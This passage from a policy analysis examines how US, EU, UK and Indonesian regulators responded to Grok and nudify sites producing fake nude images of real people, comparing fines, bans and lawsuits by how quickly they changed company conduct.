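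In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child, but in June 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. A state law requiring age checks for erotic chatbots is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than one banning the chatbots for adults.

Federal policy sometimes pushes developers towards looser limits. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". This gives developers that want government contracts a reason to stop their models from avoiding political questions or slanting their output, as Gemini's image generator did in 2024. It gives them no reason to allow faked nudes. A second order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws.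 It also proposed a federal override of such laws, but exempted those on child safety.

Washington has also put pressure on European regulators. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over matters unrelated to Grok, including misleading blue check marks. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship, including a former EU commissioner and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's attempt to have the fine annulled. The Commission replied that it had a solid case.

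Opponents of the fine believe that Europe is imposing its speech rules on American companies. That concern has some merit when the rules cover lawful opinions, but much less when the case involves images of undressed children. Their pressure can still weaken enforcement, even if X loses in court. If the Commission responds by halving its fines, or becomes half as likely to impose them, the expected cost in fines of loosening content restrictions also halves.

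### Enforcing old rules or adding new ones

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the nudification ban when it could have enforced its existing rules vigorously. X already had a duty to assess Grok and had failed to do so for years, and a new law doesn't help if regulators are slow or afraid to act. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) also describes the Grok scandal as a chance to test whether existing law worked.

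She is largely right about X, but the Digital Services Act regulates services that carry other people's content, so it doesn't directly reach a small nudify site that gives the picture to one user. Its strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The ban fills that gap because it covers the tool whether or not anyone posts the result. The case for enforcing old rules first is therefore strongest for large platforms, which do the most to spread the pictures.

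### Which measures changed conduct, and how fast

The quickest change came in January 2026, when X stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, four days after Indonesia blocked Grok. Indonesia's block was not the only pressure on X. Ofcom had just opened an investigation, California's attorney general opened one on the day of the change, and Apple was privately threatening to remove Grok from its store. X had also limited image requests to subscribers before Indonesia's block. The clearest sign that the law mattered is that X promised to block such pictures only where they were illegal.

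Fines have worked more slowly. The Commission investigated X's check marks and other practices for two years before issuing the €120 million fine, and it accepted X's proposed remedies about seven months later, in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X offered these remedies while still fighting the fine, so the Commission can get results from a company that disputes its authority. At that pace, however, a decision on Grok would not come until early 2028.

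Smaller companies sometimes move faster. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced the checks. Requiring regular reports has had mixed results. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says that X's first quarterly report to Ofcom on hate and terrorist content showed faster reviews of complaints, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how well X removed illegal material.

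| Measure | Change in conduct | Time taken | How clear the link is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | X restricted edits of real people | 4 days | Weak, because other pressure came at the same time |
| EU fine for check marks and other practices | X offered remedies that the EU accepted | About 2 years to the fine, then 7 months | Strong |
| Ofcom fine on a pornography site | The site added age checks | By the time of the fine | Fairly strong |
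| Criminal penalties in the Take It Down Act | No overall slowdown on three deepfake sites | None within the year studied | Fairly strong for committed users only |
| EU nudification ban | One of the ten largest sites apparently closed | By the first afternoon | Too early to judge |
| Virginia and Oregon suits | None known | Under two weeks so far | Too early to judge |

Companies that want to keep their customers, payment services and app store listings have changed their products under pressure. Anonymous forum users have little of this to lose, and the Take It Down Act mostly moved them from one site to another. Regulation can therefore do much more to stop a popular chatbot from making fake nude images of real people on request than to end the practice across the internet.

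The January changes also left gaps that Reuters and the Delft team later found. A regulator that closes its case when a company announces a fix may miss such gaps. In September, Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, but it will have to test those measures itself to know whether they work.
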